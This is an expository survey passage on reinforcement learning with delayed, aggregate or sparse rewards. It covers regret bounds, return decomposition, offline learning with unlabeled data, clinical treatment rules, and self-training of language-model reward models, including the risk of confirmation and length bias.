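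1. It estimates the rewards from past totals and the transition probabilities from past counts.
2. It adds random noise to the rewards, with covariance proportional to $M^{-1}$, so the noise is largest where the totals say least.
3. It adds a bonus of about $H/\sqrt n$ for each action in each state, where $n$ is the number of times it has tried that action there.
4. It computes the best policy for these altered rewards by ordinary planning, and runs it.

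The regression uses the actions the agent took, not those it expected to take, so errors in its transition estimates don't distort the reward estimates.

If $SA \ge H$, the regret is at most on the order of $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt K$. An agent that sees every step's reward can achieve regret on the order of $H\sqrt{SAK}$. For the small office with 100 states, 4 actions and 20 steps, the first bound is about 17,900 times the second.

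### What the missing detail costs

Most of that gap came from the method and its analysis, not from the missing information. *Minimax Optimal Regret Bound for Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reduced the bound to $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ for large $K$. The average loss per episode then falls to $\varepsilon$ after about $H^3SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. This essentially matches the best possible rate for a known reward when the environment can behave differently at each step, so in the long run, learning a fixed reward from totals requires almost no extra episodes.

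Learning from totals is harder when the reward function changes between episodes, because least squares has no fixed function to estimate. Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Online Markov Decision Processes with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, let an adversary choose a different reward function for each episode in advance. They proved a bound on regret against the best single policy in hindsight that grows as $\sqrt K$. Their bound also contains a factor of $H^5S^6A^{5/2}$, which Lancewicki and Mansour (2025), in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback*, reduced to $H^3S\sqrt A$.

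Lancewicki and Mansour's algorithm compares actions by $U$, the expected total reward for the whole episode, given that the agent took a certain action in a certain state. It can estimate $U$ directly from the totals of episodes in which the agent did so, and it never estimates the reward of a single step. Agents usually compare actions by $Q$, the expected reward from the action onward. Suppose the robot has typically earned 3 points by the time it reaches the kitchen, where vacuuming leads to 4 more points and mopping to 6. The $Q$ values are 4 and 6, and the $U$ values are 7 and 9. Mopping is better by 2 either way, because a choice made in the kitchen can't change what the robot earned before. For the same reason, the policy-gradient update can weight every action of a night by the same return.

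With known transitions, the algorithm's regret is on the order of $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$, provided that $SA \ge H^2$. Lancewicki and Mansour prove that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, apart from logarithmic factors. When the agent sees the reward for each step, the best rate is $H\sqrt{SAK}$, which is smaller by a factor of $H$. In their hard case, the first step takes the agent to a random state, where it stays for the rest of the episode. The agent then makes a separate choice at every step but sees only the total reward.

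The noise in the total helps explain this factor. If the rewards of 20 steps each vary by 0.5 independently, their total varies by about 2.2. If an adversary makes them all rise and fall together, the total varies by 10, while an agent that sees each step's reward still faces noise of only 0.5 per step. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) showed that an agent needn't know in advance whether the rewards are random or chosen by an adversary. With known transitions, the regret of the paper's algorithms grows logarithmically with the number of episodes when the rewards are drawn from a fixed distribution, and as the square root of that number when an adversary picks them.

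All of these bounds grow with the number of states. *Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Cassel, Luo and colleagues, 2024) removed this dependence for environments in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of $d$ known features. The agent draws several random versions of the rewards, which makes it very likely that at least one is optimistic. It then plans for each version and follows the plan with the highest predicted total. The regret is at most on the order of $\sqrt{d^5H^7K}$. For linear environments with known transitions, *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proved a rate of $d\sqrt{HK}$ that hardly depends on whether the agent sees one total or many partial ones.

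The last column of this table divides the bound for totals by the one for step rewards, using the small office and leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Result | Reward function | Transitions | Regret from totals | Regret from step rewards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efroni and colleagues | Fixed | Unknown | $S^2A^{3/2}H^{3/2}\sqrt K$ | $H\sqrt{SAK}$ | 17,900 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Fixed | Unknown | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | 1 |
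| Lancewicki and Mansour | Changing | Known | $H^2\sqrt{SAK}$ | $H\sqrt{SAK}$ | 20 |
| Lancewicki and Mansour | Changing | Unknown | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}$ | $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ | 20 |
| Liu and colleagues | Fixed, linear | Known | $d\sqrt{HK}$ | $d\sqrt{HK}$ | 1 |

These results all rely on the record of what the agent did. *Learning Markov Decision Processes under Fully Bandit Feedback* (2026) studies the case where the agent sees only the total score. Liu and colleagues report that the worst-case regret must then grow exponentially with the length of the episode.

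### Thumbs up or thumbs down

An expert may find it easier to call a night's work a success or a failure than to put a number on it. Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues (2021), in *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback*, assume that the chance of a success label is

$$\mu(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}, \qquad x = w\cdot\phi(\tau),$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ lists known features of the whole episode and the agent has to learn the weights $w$. The agent tries to earn as many success labels as possible.

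This makes the best action depend on how the night has gone so far, even if the robot is in the same place with the same things left to do. Suppose that late one night the robot can either play it safe, which leaves $x$ unchanged, or take a gamble that raises or lowers $x$ by 3 with equal probability. Gambling raises the chance of success from 5% to 25% if $x$ is −3, but lowers it from 95% to 75% if $x$ is 3.

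Chatterji and colleagues' first algorithm has regret that grows as $\sqrt N$ over $N$ episodes, but choosing its policy may take an impractical amount of computation. Their computationally efficient version has regret that grows as $N^{2/3}$, and it requires that the features add up over the steps and that the agent can explore all of them. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) extends the idea to grades with more than two levels.

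Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, use similar labels, but their agent tries to maximize the underlying sum of rewards. They asked whether it helps to divide each episode into $m$ equal segments and label each one. If the expert gives numbers, it barely helps. With thumbs up or down, it helps enormously, because the regret bound contains the factor

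$$\exp\!\left(\frac{H r_{\max}}{2m}\right),$$

where $r_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step. With 20 steps and $r_{\max} = 1$, this is about 22,000 for one label per night and 12 for four. Du and colleagues prove that an exponential factor of nearly this size is unavoidable.

The reason is that $\mu$ is almost flat at its ends. A night worth 10 points gets a thumbs up 99.995% of the time and a night worth 9 gets one 99.988% of the time, so the robot would need a huge number of labels to tell them apart. If the expert labels each quarter of the night instead, those figures become 92.4% and 90.5%. Liu and colleagues also let the algorithm choose where to divide each episode, but their bound was best for equal segments.

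A yes-or-no label doesn't have to follow this curve. In a hard case from *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), the label is either 0 or $H$, and its average is the true return. Least squares still works on such labels, but they are very noisy. With $H = 20$ steps, a night with a true return of 10 is labeled 0 or 20 with equal probability.

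The finding that partial scores add little assumes that the expert's total is as accurate as the sum of separate scores would be. A person rating eight hours of cleaning from memory may give a much less accurate total.

### Return decomposition

Deep reinforcement learning has its own way of dividing a total among steps, called return decomposition. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, trained a network with memory to read an episode from the beginning and predict its final return after every step. If $g_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, that step's new reward is

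$$g_t - g_{t-1}.$$

Suppose the network predicts a score of 0.5 at the start of the night. The prediction rises to 0.6 when the robot cleans under the desks and falls to 0.2 when it throws away somebody's phone. The inspector gives the night 0.25. The robot gets rewards of 0.5 at the start, 0.1 for the desks, −0.4 for the phone, and a correction of 0.05 at the end. These add up to 0.25, so every labeled episode keeps its true total and the best policy doesn't change. An unlabeled night has no score to correct toward, so its rewards add up to the network's final prediction, which is a pseudo-label.

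On small artificial tasks, RUDDER's advantage over standard methods appeared to grow exponentially with the delay of the reward. Its advantage was more modest on 52 Atari games, where it learned faster than PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, on 32 games and had higher final scores on 29. If the two methods were equally good, one of them would still score higher on at least 29 games about half the time. The gains were clearest in games with long delays, such as Bowling. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that the network takes extra time to train, handles very long sequences poorly and can introduce misleading rewards.

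*Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several simpler successors. One trains a network to predict a reward for each step and minimizes

$$\left(R - \sum_{h=1}^{H}\hat r_\phi(s_h,a_h)\right)^2,$$

which is the least-squares method with a neural network in place of a table. Another, IRCR, gives every step an equal share of the total. On the two nights with actions A and B, that would value A at 1.375 and B at 1.625 on average. The order is right, but the difference is a quarter of its true size. A third method, RRD, fits the total using a random sample of the steps, which takes less computation on long episodes but makes the estimates less accurate.

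### Long language-model episodes

A conversation with a language model, or a long task for an agent that uses tools, often gets a score only at the end. GRPO usually gives every token of a response the same advantage. If a response contains 99 good steps and one mistake that makes it fail, training discourages all 100 steps. Good steps also appear in successful responses, so these errors in assigning credit tend to cancel over many responses, but the noise slows learning.

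With text, unlike in a real office, a trainer can return to any point in a response and generate new endings from there. If 8 of 10 endings succeed when they start just before a certain step, and 2 of 10 succeed when they start just after it, the step lowered the chance of success by about 60 percentage points. Process reward models can learn from such estimates. But judging this one step takes 20 final scores, which a program can easily provide but which would be far too expensive to get from a doctor.

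The theory for flexible models such as neural networks is less reassuring than the bounds for small environments. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an algorithm that needs only a score for each episode, and conditions under which these scores are as informative as step rewards. It also proves that without those conditions, learning from episode scores can require exponentially many episodes on a problem that is easy with step rewards, even if each episode has only two steps.

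### When one mistake spoils the task

Least squares assumes the score is a sum. Suppose instead the owner gives the robot 1 if it both empties the trash and locks the door, and 0 otherwise. If the robot has tried all four combinations equally often, least squares assigns each job a value of 1/3.

One policy always empties the trash and never locks the door. Another does both jobs on 30% of nights and neither on the rest. The additive model predicts an average score of 0.33 for the first and 0.20 for the second, but the true averages are 0 and 0.30. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because no pair of separate values for the two jobs can reproduce this owner's scores.

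Other methods can handle such a score. Chatterji and colleagues' model can represent it closely if one of its features records whether the robot did both jobs, but someone has to think of that feature in advance. RUDDER's network takes the whole episode as input, so it could learn that the robot's other work counts for nothing if the door is unlocked. A policy-gradient method can use the score unchanged.

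The robot could also keep a list of finished jobs as part of its state. The reward would then depend only on the final state, and additive methods would work again. But with 20 jobs, the list would turn each original state into more than a million states. A single flag for "something has gone wrong" would only double the number of states, but the robot would have to recognize its own mistakes to set it, and it needed the inspector for that.

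## Learning from stored data with few rewards

Suppose the cleaning robot's owner has recordings of 1,000 past nights but inspection scores for only 50 of them. Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on such stored data, without letting the agent try anything new. It suits medicine and robotics, where trial and error can be dangerous or expensive. The main difficulty is that the agent can't test its value estimates by acting. If no recording shows the robot mopping a carpet, the algorithm may wrongly estimate that this would go well, and training won't correct the error. Most offline methods therefore keep the policy close to the behavior in the data, or lower the estimated value of unfamiliar actions.

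The agent must learn from data already recorded, whereas in reward-free exploration it can choose what data to collect. The owner can discard the 950 unscored nights, predict their rewards, or set their rewards to zero. Discarding them loses most of the evidence about how the office works. Predicting their rewards risks overestimates, and training will push the policy toward whatever is overestimated. Setting the rewards to zero is wrong for every good night, but it has often worked.

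### Labels for a robot arm

*Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning* (Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues, 2020) trained a simulated robot arm on four tasks, including putting an object into a box and stacking a banana. The reward was 1 at every step where the task was solved and 0 otherwise. Each task had about 8,000 stored episodes, half of them available for training a reward predictor.

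The study compared labels for whole episodes with labels for single steps. An episode-level label marks an episode as a success but doesn't show when the arm succeeded. Each episode ended 20 steps after the arm solved the task, so in a successful episode of 200 steps, only about the last 20 have a reward of 1. "Flat" labels instead give 1 to every step of a labeled success and 0 to every step of an unlabeled episode, even though some unlabeled episodes also succeeded. Using flat labels directly as rewards worked well on some tasks, but on two others it did worse than imitating the labeled successes. Training a reward predictor on flat labels, with adjustments for the wrong ones, gave much better results.

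Konyushkova and colleagues improved on this by assigning the steps in each labeled success a reward of 0 up to a chosen step and 1 afterward. They then split the episodes into two halves, trained a predictor on each half, and used its predictions as pseudo-labels for the other half. The split keeps a predictor from reproducing labels it has memorized. After several rounds, this method was among the best on all four tasks, using 181 to 371 labeled successes per task.

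With step-level labels, 16 to 47 episodes per task were enough, but only in combination with the unlabeled data. A predictor trained on the labeled episodes alone sometimes led to a policy no better than imitation. When the researchers added the unlabeled episodes with a flat zero at every step, the policy came close to one trained on the true rewards. The loss was

$$L(\phi) = \underset{\text{labeled}}{\mathrm{mean}}\left[-r\log \hat r_\phi - (1-r)\log(1-\hat r_\phi)\right] + \underset{\text{unlabeled}}{\mathrm{mean}}\left[-\log(1-\hat r_\phi)\right],$$

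where $r$ is the true reward of a step and $\hat r_\phi$ is the prediction. Suppose a finished stack appears in 10% of the labeled steps and 4% of the unlabeled ones. The loss is lowest if the predictor gives it 0.10/(0.10 + 0.04) = 0.71 instead of 1. A dropped banana, which never earns a reward in the labeled data, gets 0. The score for the finished stack is too low, but the order is right. The labeled episodes were all successes, so the zeros probably helped by showing the predictor what failed attempts look like.

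The label counts understate the labeling involved, because the researchers labeled another 59 to 101 episodes per task to choose among predictors. The box task, for example, needed 117 labeled episodes in total, not 28. The labels also came from the simulator, so they contained no human mistakes.

The results also depended on the offline algorithm. The main algorithm, critic-regularized regression, imitates stored actions but gives more weight to those that seem to lead to higher rewards. Another algorithm, D4PG, reached reasonable scores on two tasks with the true rewards but failed completely with learned ones. Konyushkova and colleagues suggest that imitation made critic-regularized regression less sensitive to errors in the reward.

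### When zeros keep the right order

*How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses no reward predictor. Its method, unlabeled data sharing, shifts the reward scale so that the lowest possible reward is zero, gives every unlabeled step a reward of zero, and runs an ordinary offline algorithm on all the data. Without the shift, a zero would make the unlabeled steps look best in a task where every reward is a penalty.

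Let $f(s,a)$ be the fraction of the stored examples of action $a$ in state $s$ that have a label. If the labeled examples are typical, the average reward in the training data is

$$\tilde r(s,a) = f(s,a)\,r(s,a).$$

Suppose the robot can mop or sweep the kitchen, with average true rewards of 0.8 and 0.4:

| | Mopping | Sweeping |
|---|---|---|
| True average reward | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Average if 10% of each has labels | 0.08 | 0.04 |
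| Average if 10% of mopping and 50% of sweeping has labels | 0.08 | 0.20 |

When sweeping and mopping are equally likely to be labeled, both rewards shrink to a tenth and mopping still looks better. If sweeping is more than twice as likely to be labeled, the robot learns to sweep, even though sweeping's true reward is half as large. This could happen if an inspector mostly came on nights when the mop was broken.

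If the labeled fraction is the same everywhere, the best policy doesn't change, but training may still produce a different one. Many offline algorithms subtract a penalty for departing from the stored behavior. Dividing the rewards by ten without changing the penalty has the same effect as multiplying the penalty by ten, so the policy stays closer to the data.

### Wider coverage at the price of bias

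As in the 2016 proposal, an unlabeled step is useful because it shows where an action led. In one of Yu and colleagues' tests, a simulated four-legged robot had to navigate a maze. Trained on 10,000 labeled steps from an expert, it scored 17. Adding a large unlabeled dataset with zero rewards raised the score to 83, the same as with true rewards on all the data. The labeled steps showed that reaching the goal was rewarded, and the unlabeled ones showed more ways through the maze. In a larger maze, the score rose from 1 to 33, compared with 50 with true rewards.

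Yu and colleagues prove a bound that includes both the reward bias and the sampling error, which comes from having too few examples of each situation. The reward bias grows in proportion to the task's effective length, $1/(1-\gamma)$. The sampling error grows with the square of that length and shrinks with the square root of the amount of data, so extra data helps more on long tasks. But to reduce the sampling error to the same order as the bias, the unlabeled data must enlarge the dataset by a factor of about the effective length squared. For $\gamma = 0.99$, the effective length is 100, so the dataset must become about 10,000 times as large.

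The experiments with a simulated one-legged robot used about 100 times as much unlabeled as labeled data. On the scale below, an expert policy scores about 100 and a random one about 0. "Medium" data came from a partly trained policy.

| Labeled data | Unlabeled data | Labeled data only | Zero labels | Zero labels, selected data | True rewards on all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Random | 77 | 79 | 82 | 86 |
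| Expert | Medium | 77 | 65 | 78 | 65 |
| Expert | Expert | 77 | 108 | 106 | 112 |
| Medium | Random | 29 | 10 | 33 | 39 |
| Medium | Expert | 29 | 107 | 109 | 108 |
| Random | Medium | 10 | 47 | 64 | 70 |
| Random | Expert | 10 | 96 | 101 | 103 |

Adding the unlabeled data with every reward set to zero beat using the labeled data alone in five of the seven cases. In the expert–medium case, it lowered the score from 77 to 65, but true rewards gave the same result, so the wrong labels did not cause the drop. In the medium–random case, the wrong labels reduced the score from 39 with true rewards to 10. The high scores with unlabeled expert data are weak evidence for zero rewards, because about 99% of the data then came from an expert, and an algorithm that stays close to its data was bound to do well.

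The "selected data" column shows results using only unlabeled steps whose estimated value is high compared with that of the labeled ones. This selection raised the score in six of the seven cases and fixed both failures.

Setting missing rewards to zero also worked better than predicting them in Yu and colleagues' single-task tests. Policies trained on predicted rewards scored 0 in both mazes. Yu and colleagues point out that a zero label may be too low but never too high, so the policy can't exploit overestimated rewards as it can with a predictor.

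### Pessimistic reward prediction

Penalizing disagreement within an ensemble, as Coste and colleagues did for language models, can also guard against overestimates on stored data. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *The Provable Benefits of Unsupervised Data Sharing for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train ten reward predictors on the labeled data and score each step with a rule of the form

$$\hat r(s,a) = \max\{\mu(s,a) - k\,\sigma(s,a),\; 0\},$$

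where $\mu$ is the mean of the ten predictions, $\sigma$ is their standard deviation and $k$ sets the amount of caution. If the predictors give an unfamiliar way of cleaning a mean of 0.80 with a standard deviation of 0.30, it scores 0.20 with $k = 2$ and 0 with $k = 3$. Plain reward prediction is the case $k = 0$, and a very large $k$ gives zero labels wherever the predictors disagree at all. The algorithm increases $k$ when the predicted rewards on the unlabeled data are lower on average than those on the labeled data, a sign that the two sets differ.

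For environments in which rewards and transitions are linear functions of $d$ known features, Hu and colleagues prove that a version of this method falls short of the best policy by at most an amount on the order of

$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{d^3}{N_0C_0 + N_1C_1}} \;+\; \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{d^2}{N_0C_0}},$$

leaving out logarithms. There are $N_0$ labeled and $N_1$ unlabeled steps, and $C_0$ and $C_1$ measure how well each set covers what the best policy would do. If the owner has 1,000 labeled steps and adds 99,000 equally useful unlabeled ones, the first term falls to a tenth of its size. The second term, which comes from uncertainty about the reward, doesn't change. Halving it takes four times as many labels. If the labeled data contain nothing like the best policy's behavior, $C_0$ is zero and the bound guarantees nothing.

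In experiments on the one-legged robot and a two-legged walker, the best method depended on which data had labels:

| Robot | Labeled data | Unlabeled data | Zero labels | Plain prediction | Pessimistic prediction | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-legged | Random | Expert | 4 | 85 | 92 | 40 |
| One-legged | Expert | Random | 53 | 28 | 43 | 18 |
| Walker | Random | Expert | 0 | 95 | 101 | 16 |
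| Walker | Expert | Random | 26 | 3 | 40 | 23 |

The top row contradicts the result of Yu and colleagues, who scored 96 with zero labels on the same robot with the same kinds of data. Hu and colleagues used a different offline algorithm and a much higher ratio of labeled to unlabeled data, so random behavior made up a third of their data instead of 1%. All the visible rewards were in that third, which probably led the algorithm to copy the random behavior, as in the kitchen where sweeping had more labels. Plain prediction also beat zero labels on all four of their multi-task maze datasets, whereas Yu and colleagues had found the opposite on theirs. The 2022 result that a trainer doesn't need a reward predictor therefore depends on the algorithm and the mix of data.

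True rewards did worse than pessimistic predictions in all four rows, so these scores don't simply measure how accurate the rewards were. Pessimism may have helped the offline algorithm in other ways, such as steering it away from unfamiliar behavior.

### Less pessimism and better-chosen labels

To be cautious, the theoretical method of Hu and colleagues lowers both the predicted rewards and the estimated long-term values. In *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Zhu, Zhou and colleagues need a lower bound only on the reward. They observe that unlabeled data usually far outnumber labeled data. This fits the bound above, in which uncertainty about the reward remains when unlabeled data are plentiful. Their approach is simpler and works with many existing algorithms, and one of its intended uses is deep brain stimulation. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function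 Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also estimates the missing rewards, but uses kernel methods, which can represent more complicated patterns than linear functions of a few features.

In *Which Rewards Matter?* (2025), the trainer chooses a limited number of states to label, aiming for the set whose labels lead to the best policy. Every stored step in those states gets its true reward, and all other steps get zero, as in Yu and colleagues' method. The labeled fraction is therefore 1 in some states and 0 in others. Two actions in the same state keep the order of their immediate rewards, but a state without labels appears to give no reward. If the trainer labels the kitchen but not the meeting room, the robot has no reason to clean the meeting room.

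A trainer who can choose which data to label may therefore do better by concentrating labels where they affect decisions, even though evenly spread labels were the safe case in the 2022 analysis. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) also addresses which data to label, but uses the labels to train a reward model. The model can then predict rewards for the meeting room from the expert's labels for the kitchen, though the predictions will be poor if the two rooms need different work.

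### Clinical records with few true outcomes

Hospitals have large stores of data with few rewards. A patient's record lists every treatment, but whether the treatment worked may appear only in a doctor's notes, which somebody has to read. Records also contain proxy rewards called *surrogate outcomes*, such as billing codes or mentions of surgery. These are available for every patient but are not accurate enough to replace the true outcome.

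*Semi-Supervised Off Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Sonabend-W, Laha and colleagues, 2020) used such records to learn when to give patients with inflammatory bowel disease infliximab and when to give them adalimumab. The doctor chooses a drug at the start and again after six months. The outcomes $Y_1$ and $Y_2$ show whether the patient was responding after six and twelve months. Reviewers had read the charts of 135 patients to find these outcomes, and another 1,272 patients had only surrogates.

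The method is a form of Q-learning, which works backward from the last decision:

$$Q_2 = \mathbb{E}[Y_2 \mid \text{history}, A_2], \qquad Q_1 = \mathbb{E}\left[Y_1 + \max_{a} Q_2 \mid \text{history}, A_1\right].$$

Here $A_1$ and $A_2$ are the two treatment choices. The history at the second decision includes $Y_1$, so for an unlabeled patient, one of the inputs is missing as well as the result. The researchers handle this in three steps:

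1. *Imputation.* They fit a flexible model to the labeled patients that predicts the missing outcomes, and the products of outcomes that the regression needs, from each patient's history, treatments and surrogates.
2. *Refitting.* They compare predicted and true outcomes on labeled patients whom the model has not seen, and add corrections that remove systematic errors.
3. *Projection.* They fit $Q_2$ and then $Q_1$ to the corrected predictions for the unlabeled patients.

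The surrogates help only in the first two steps. For example, a mention of surgery after treatment helps reveal how the treatment went, but a doctor can't use it to choose that treatment.

### A doubly robust estimate and its safety claim

The researchers also wanted to know how well patients would do under the learned rule. For a single decision, a doubly robust estimate of this is

$$\hat V = \mathrm{mean}\left[Q(x, d(x)) + \frac{\mathbf{1}[A = d(x)]}{\pi(A \mid x)}\,\bigl(Y - Q(x,A)\bigr)\right],$$

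where $x$ is the patient's history, $d(x)$ is the treatment the rule recommends, $A$ is the treatment the patient got and $\pi$ is the probability of getting it. The form is that of the single-step corrected reward, except that doctors don't assign treatments by a known random draw, so $\pi$ is usually an estimate.

Suppose the rule recommends adalimumab for a group of patients, 25% of whom received it. The model predicts that 60% will respond, but the true figure is 50%. If $\pi$ is correctly estimated at 25%, the correction averages 0.25 × (0.5 − 0.6)/0.25 = −0.1, which brings the estimate to the correct 50%. If the model's prediction is right, the correction averages zero whatever the estimate of $\pi$. If the model predicts 60% and the researchers also wrongly estimate $\pi$ at 50%, the correction averages only −0.05 and the estimate is 55%. The estimate is therefore reliable in large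 samples if either the outcome model or the treatment model is right. Both cases assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the doctor's choice and the outcome.

For unlabeled patients, Sonabend-W and colleagues replace the terms that depend on missing outcomes with predictions, which they again correct using the labeled patients. They call the approach safe because, in theory, it is at least as precise as using the labeled patients alone, even if the imputation model is wrong. This guarantee holds for large samples, requires additional corrections in the refitting step, and assumes that the labeled patients are a random sample.

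In simulations with the same numbers of patients as the bowel-disease data, the method usually reduced the standard errors of the estimated treatment effects by more than a third. But in simulations that also imitated the structure of those records, one coefficient's standard error rose from 0.10 with labels alone to 0.14 or 0.15 with the unlabeled patients, depending on the imputation model. This coefficient measures how the first outcome affects the second, so it relies on the first outcome, which is missing for unlabeled patients. The abstract of the published version, *Semi-Supervised Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning and Value Estimation for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2023), no longer calls the method safe. It keeps the claim about precision and describes the method as robust to bias from a wrong imputation model.

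On the real records, the learned rule had an estimated value of 0.87 responses per patient out of a possible two, with a standard error of 0.397. Learning from labels alone produced a slightly different rule, with an estimated value of 0.85 and a standard error of 0.486. The unlabeled records improved precision about as much as reviewing 67 more charts would have. But the 95% confidence interval for the first rule's value still runs from about 0.1 to 1.6, which is far too wide to show whether the rule would improve on what doctors already do.

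In *Doubly Robust Estimation of Optimal Individual Treatment Regime in A Semi-supervised Framework*, Li, Peng and Zhou study a single treatment decision and search directly for the rule with the best estimated outcome. Unlabeled records reduce the variance of their estimates, but the error still shrinks only with the cube root of the number of labeled records. If the ratio of labeled to unlabeled records stays the same, halving the error takes eight times as many of both.

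## Training language-model reward models on their own labels

Konyushkova and colleagues improved a robot's reward predictor by retraining it on pseudo-labels. This approach, called self-training, also suits language-model reward models, because a language model can write as many unlabeled responses as the trainer wants. An expert comparison, by contrast, takes 5 to 10 minutes and can cost as much as $10 to $30, according to Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*.

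### The self-training loop

He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, used a reward model that reads two responses and gives the probability that each is better. They trained it as follows:

1. Fit the model to the pairs that already have labels.
2. Have it pick the better response in every unlabeled pair. Its pick is the pseudo-label.
3. Keep the pairs where it gives its pick a probability of at least 0.8.
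4. Train it further on the original labels and the kept pseudo-labels together.
5. Return to step 2 and label all the unlabeled pairs again.

They started with about 700,000 labeled comparisons from eight public datasets and hid most of the labels. The table shows how often each model picked the better response on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models on which guessing scores 50%:

| Training | Gemma-2B, 1/4 of labels | Llama3-8B, 1/16 of labels |
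|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3% | 52.0% |
| Visible labels only | 52.4% | 68.8% |
| Self-training, round 1 | 55.3% | 79.0% |
| Self-training, round 2 | 62.2% | 82.8% |
| Self-training, round 3 | 62.5% | 84.2% |
| All labels | 65.8% | 86.2% |

Self-training gave Gemma about 76% of the improvement it would have got from the hidden labels, and Llama about 88%. But the one-sixteenth of the labels that the models started with was still 43,750 comparisons, which would cost $437,500 at $10 each. He et al. warn that a model starting with too few labels may produce poor pseudo-labels and then learn from its own errors.

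### Comparing the best response with the worst

*West-of-N* (Pace, Mallinson and colleagues, 2024) chooses pairs of responses that are easier to label correctly. For each prompt, it samples 64 responses from the policy, picks the best and worst according to the current reward model, and trains a new reward model on that pair.

They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, starting from half of the available human labels. The last column shows how often the best of 64 summaries, as chosen by the reward model, beat a single ordinary one according to a separate preference model:

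| Pseudo-labeled pairs added | Accuracy on human comparisons | Win rate of chosen summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.9% | 85.2% |
| Two random responses | 70.2% | 85.0% |
| Best and a random one | 69.5% | 87.0% |
| Best and worst | 72.5% | 90.4% |

Labeling random pairs without a filter made the reward model slightly worse. Best-and-worst pairs raised accuracy by up to 2.3 percentage points across the datasets, compared with about 1 point from doubling the number of human labels. Pace and colleagues suggest that these pairs helped more because the policy generated the responses in them, while the human labels were often for responses unlike the policy's.

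They also prove that if the reward model's preference probabilities are never off by more than $\varepsilon$, the chance that a best-and-worst pair has the right label approaches a limit of at least $1 - 2\varepsilon$ as the number of samples grows. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is 90%. The proof assumes that every prompt has some pair of possible responses in which one is certain to be preferred. The condition on $\varepsilon$ is harder to meet, because it has to hold for every pair, including strange ones. Searching through many responses can also turn up those that the reward model overrates most, although Pace and colleagues saw no sign of this with up to 64 responses.

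### Confirmation bias

If pseudo-labels are 90% accurate, 1,000 accepted pairs contain 100 errors. How much harm they do depends on what they have in common. Suppose the longer response is better in 850 of the pairs and the shorter one in the other 150:

| | Random errors | Errors that favor length |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels where the longer response is better | 85 of 850 | 0 of 850 |
| Wrong labels where the shorter response is better | 15 of 150 | 100 of 150 |
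| Pairs labeled in favor of the longer response | 780 | 950 |

If the errors are random, 90% of the labels in both groups are right, so the model can still learn when a short answer is better. If the errors all favor longer answers, two-thirds of the labels in the second group are wrong. The retrained model becomes more confident that longer is better, so more of its mistakes pass the threshold in the next round. This problem, called confirmation bias, can get worse with further rounds of self-training.

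A reward model can learn a bias from the original labels that self-training does not correct. In experiments by He and colleagues, Gemma's accuracy rose from 53% to 94% on ordinary chat questions but fell from 50% to 36% on hard ones. They attribute this to length, because the ordinary questions tend to favor long responses and the hard ones short responses. Training on the visible labels had already lowered accuracy on the hard questions to 36%, and self-training did not repair the drop. With all the labels, accuracy on those questions would have been 38%.

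Policy training can then enlarge the bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that RLHF greatly amplifies a slight preference for length in the data. The paper also cites two corrections that removed length from the reward altogether but lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response.

### Held-out labels and the limits of confidence

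A confidence threshold works only if the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right 90% of the time when it reports 90% confidence. To check calibration, the trainer has to keep some expert labels out of training.

Suppose the trainer holds out 500 expert comparisons, and the model's confidence is above the threshold on 200 of them. It gets 180 right, or 90%, which looks fine. But if the shorter response is better in 30 of the 200 and the model gets only 10 of those right, it has the length bias from the table. The trainer will find this only by checking accuracy separately for comparisons where the shorter response is better and those where the longer one is, which requires already suspecting length. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) studies a more general way to find patterned errors. It changed 6.56% of 15,000 training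 labels to favor longer responses, then searched for the changed labels by estimating how each label affected the trained model.

Raising the confidence threshold usually removes errors, but it also removes the pairs the model would learn most from. With the usual comparison loss, a pair's effect on the difference between the two scores is proportional to $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model already gives to the answer labeled as better. A pair at 60% confidence therefore has 40 times the effect of one at 99%. A strict filter keeps mostly easy pairs, such as a good answer next to gibberish, and leaves out close calls between two good answers.

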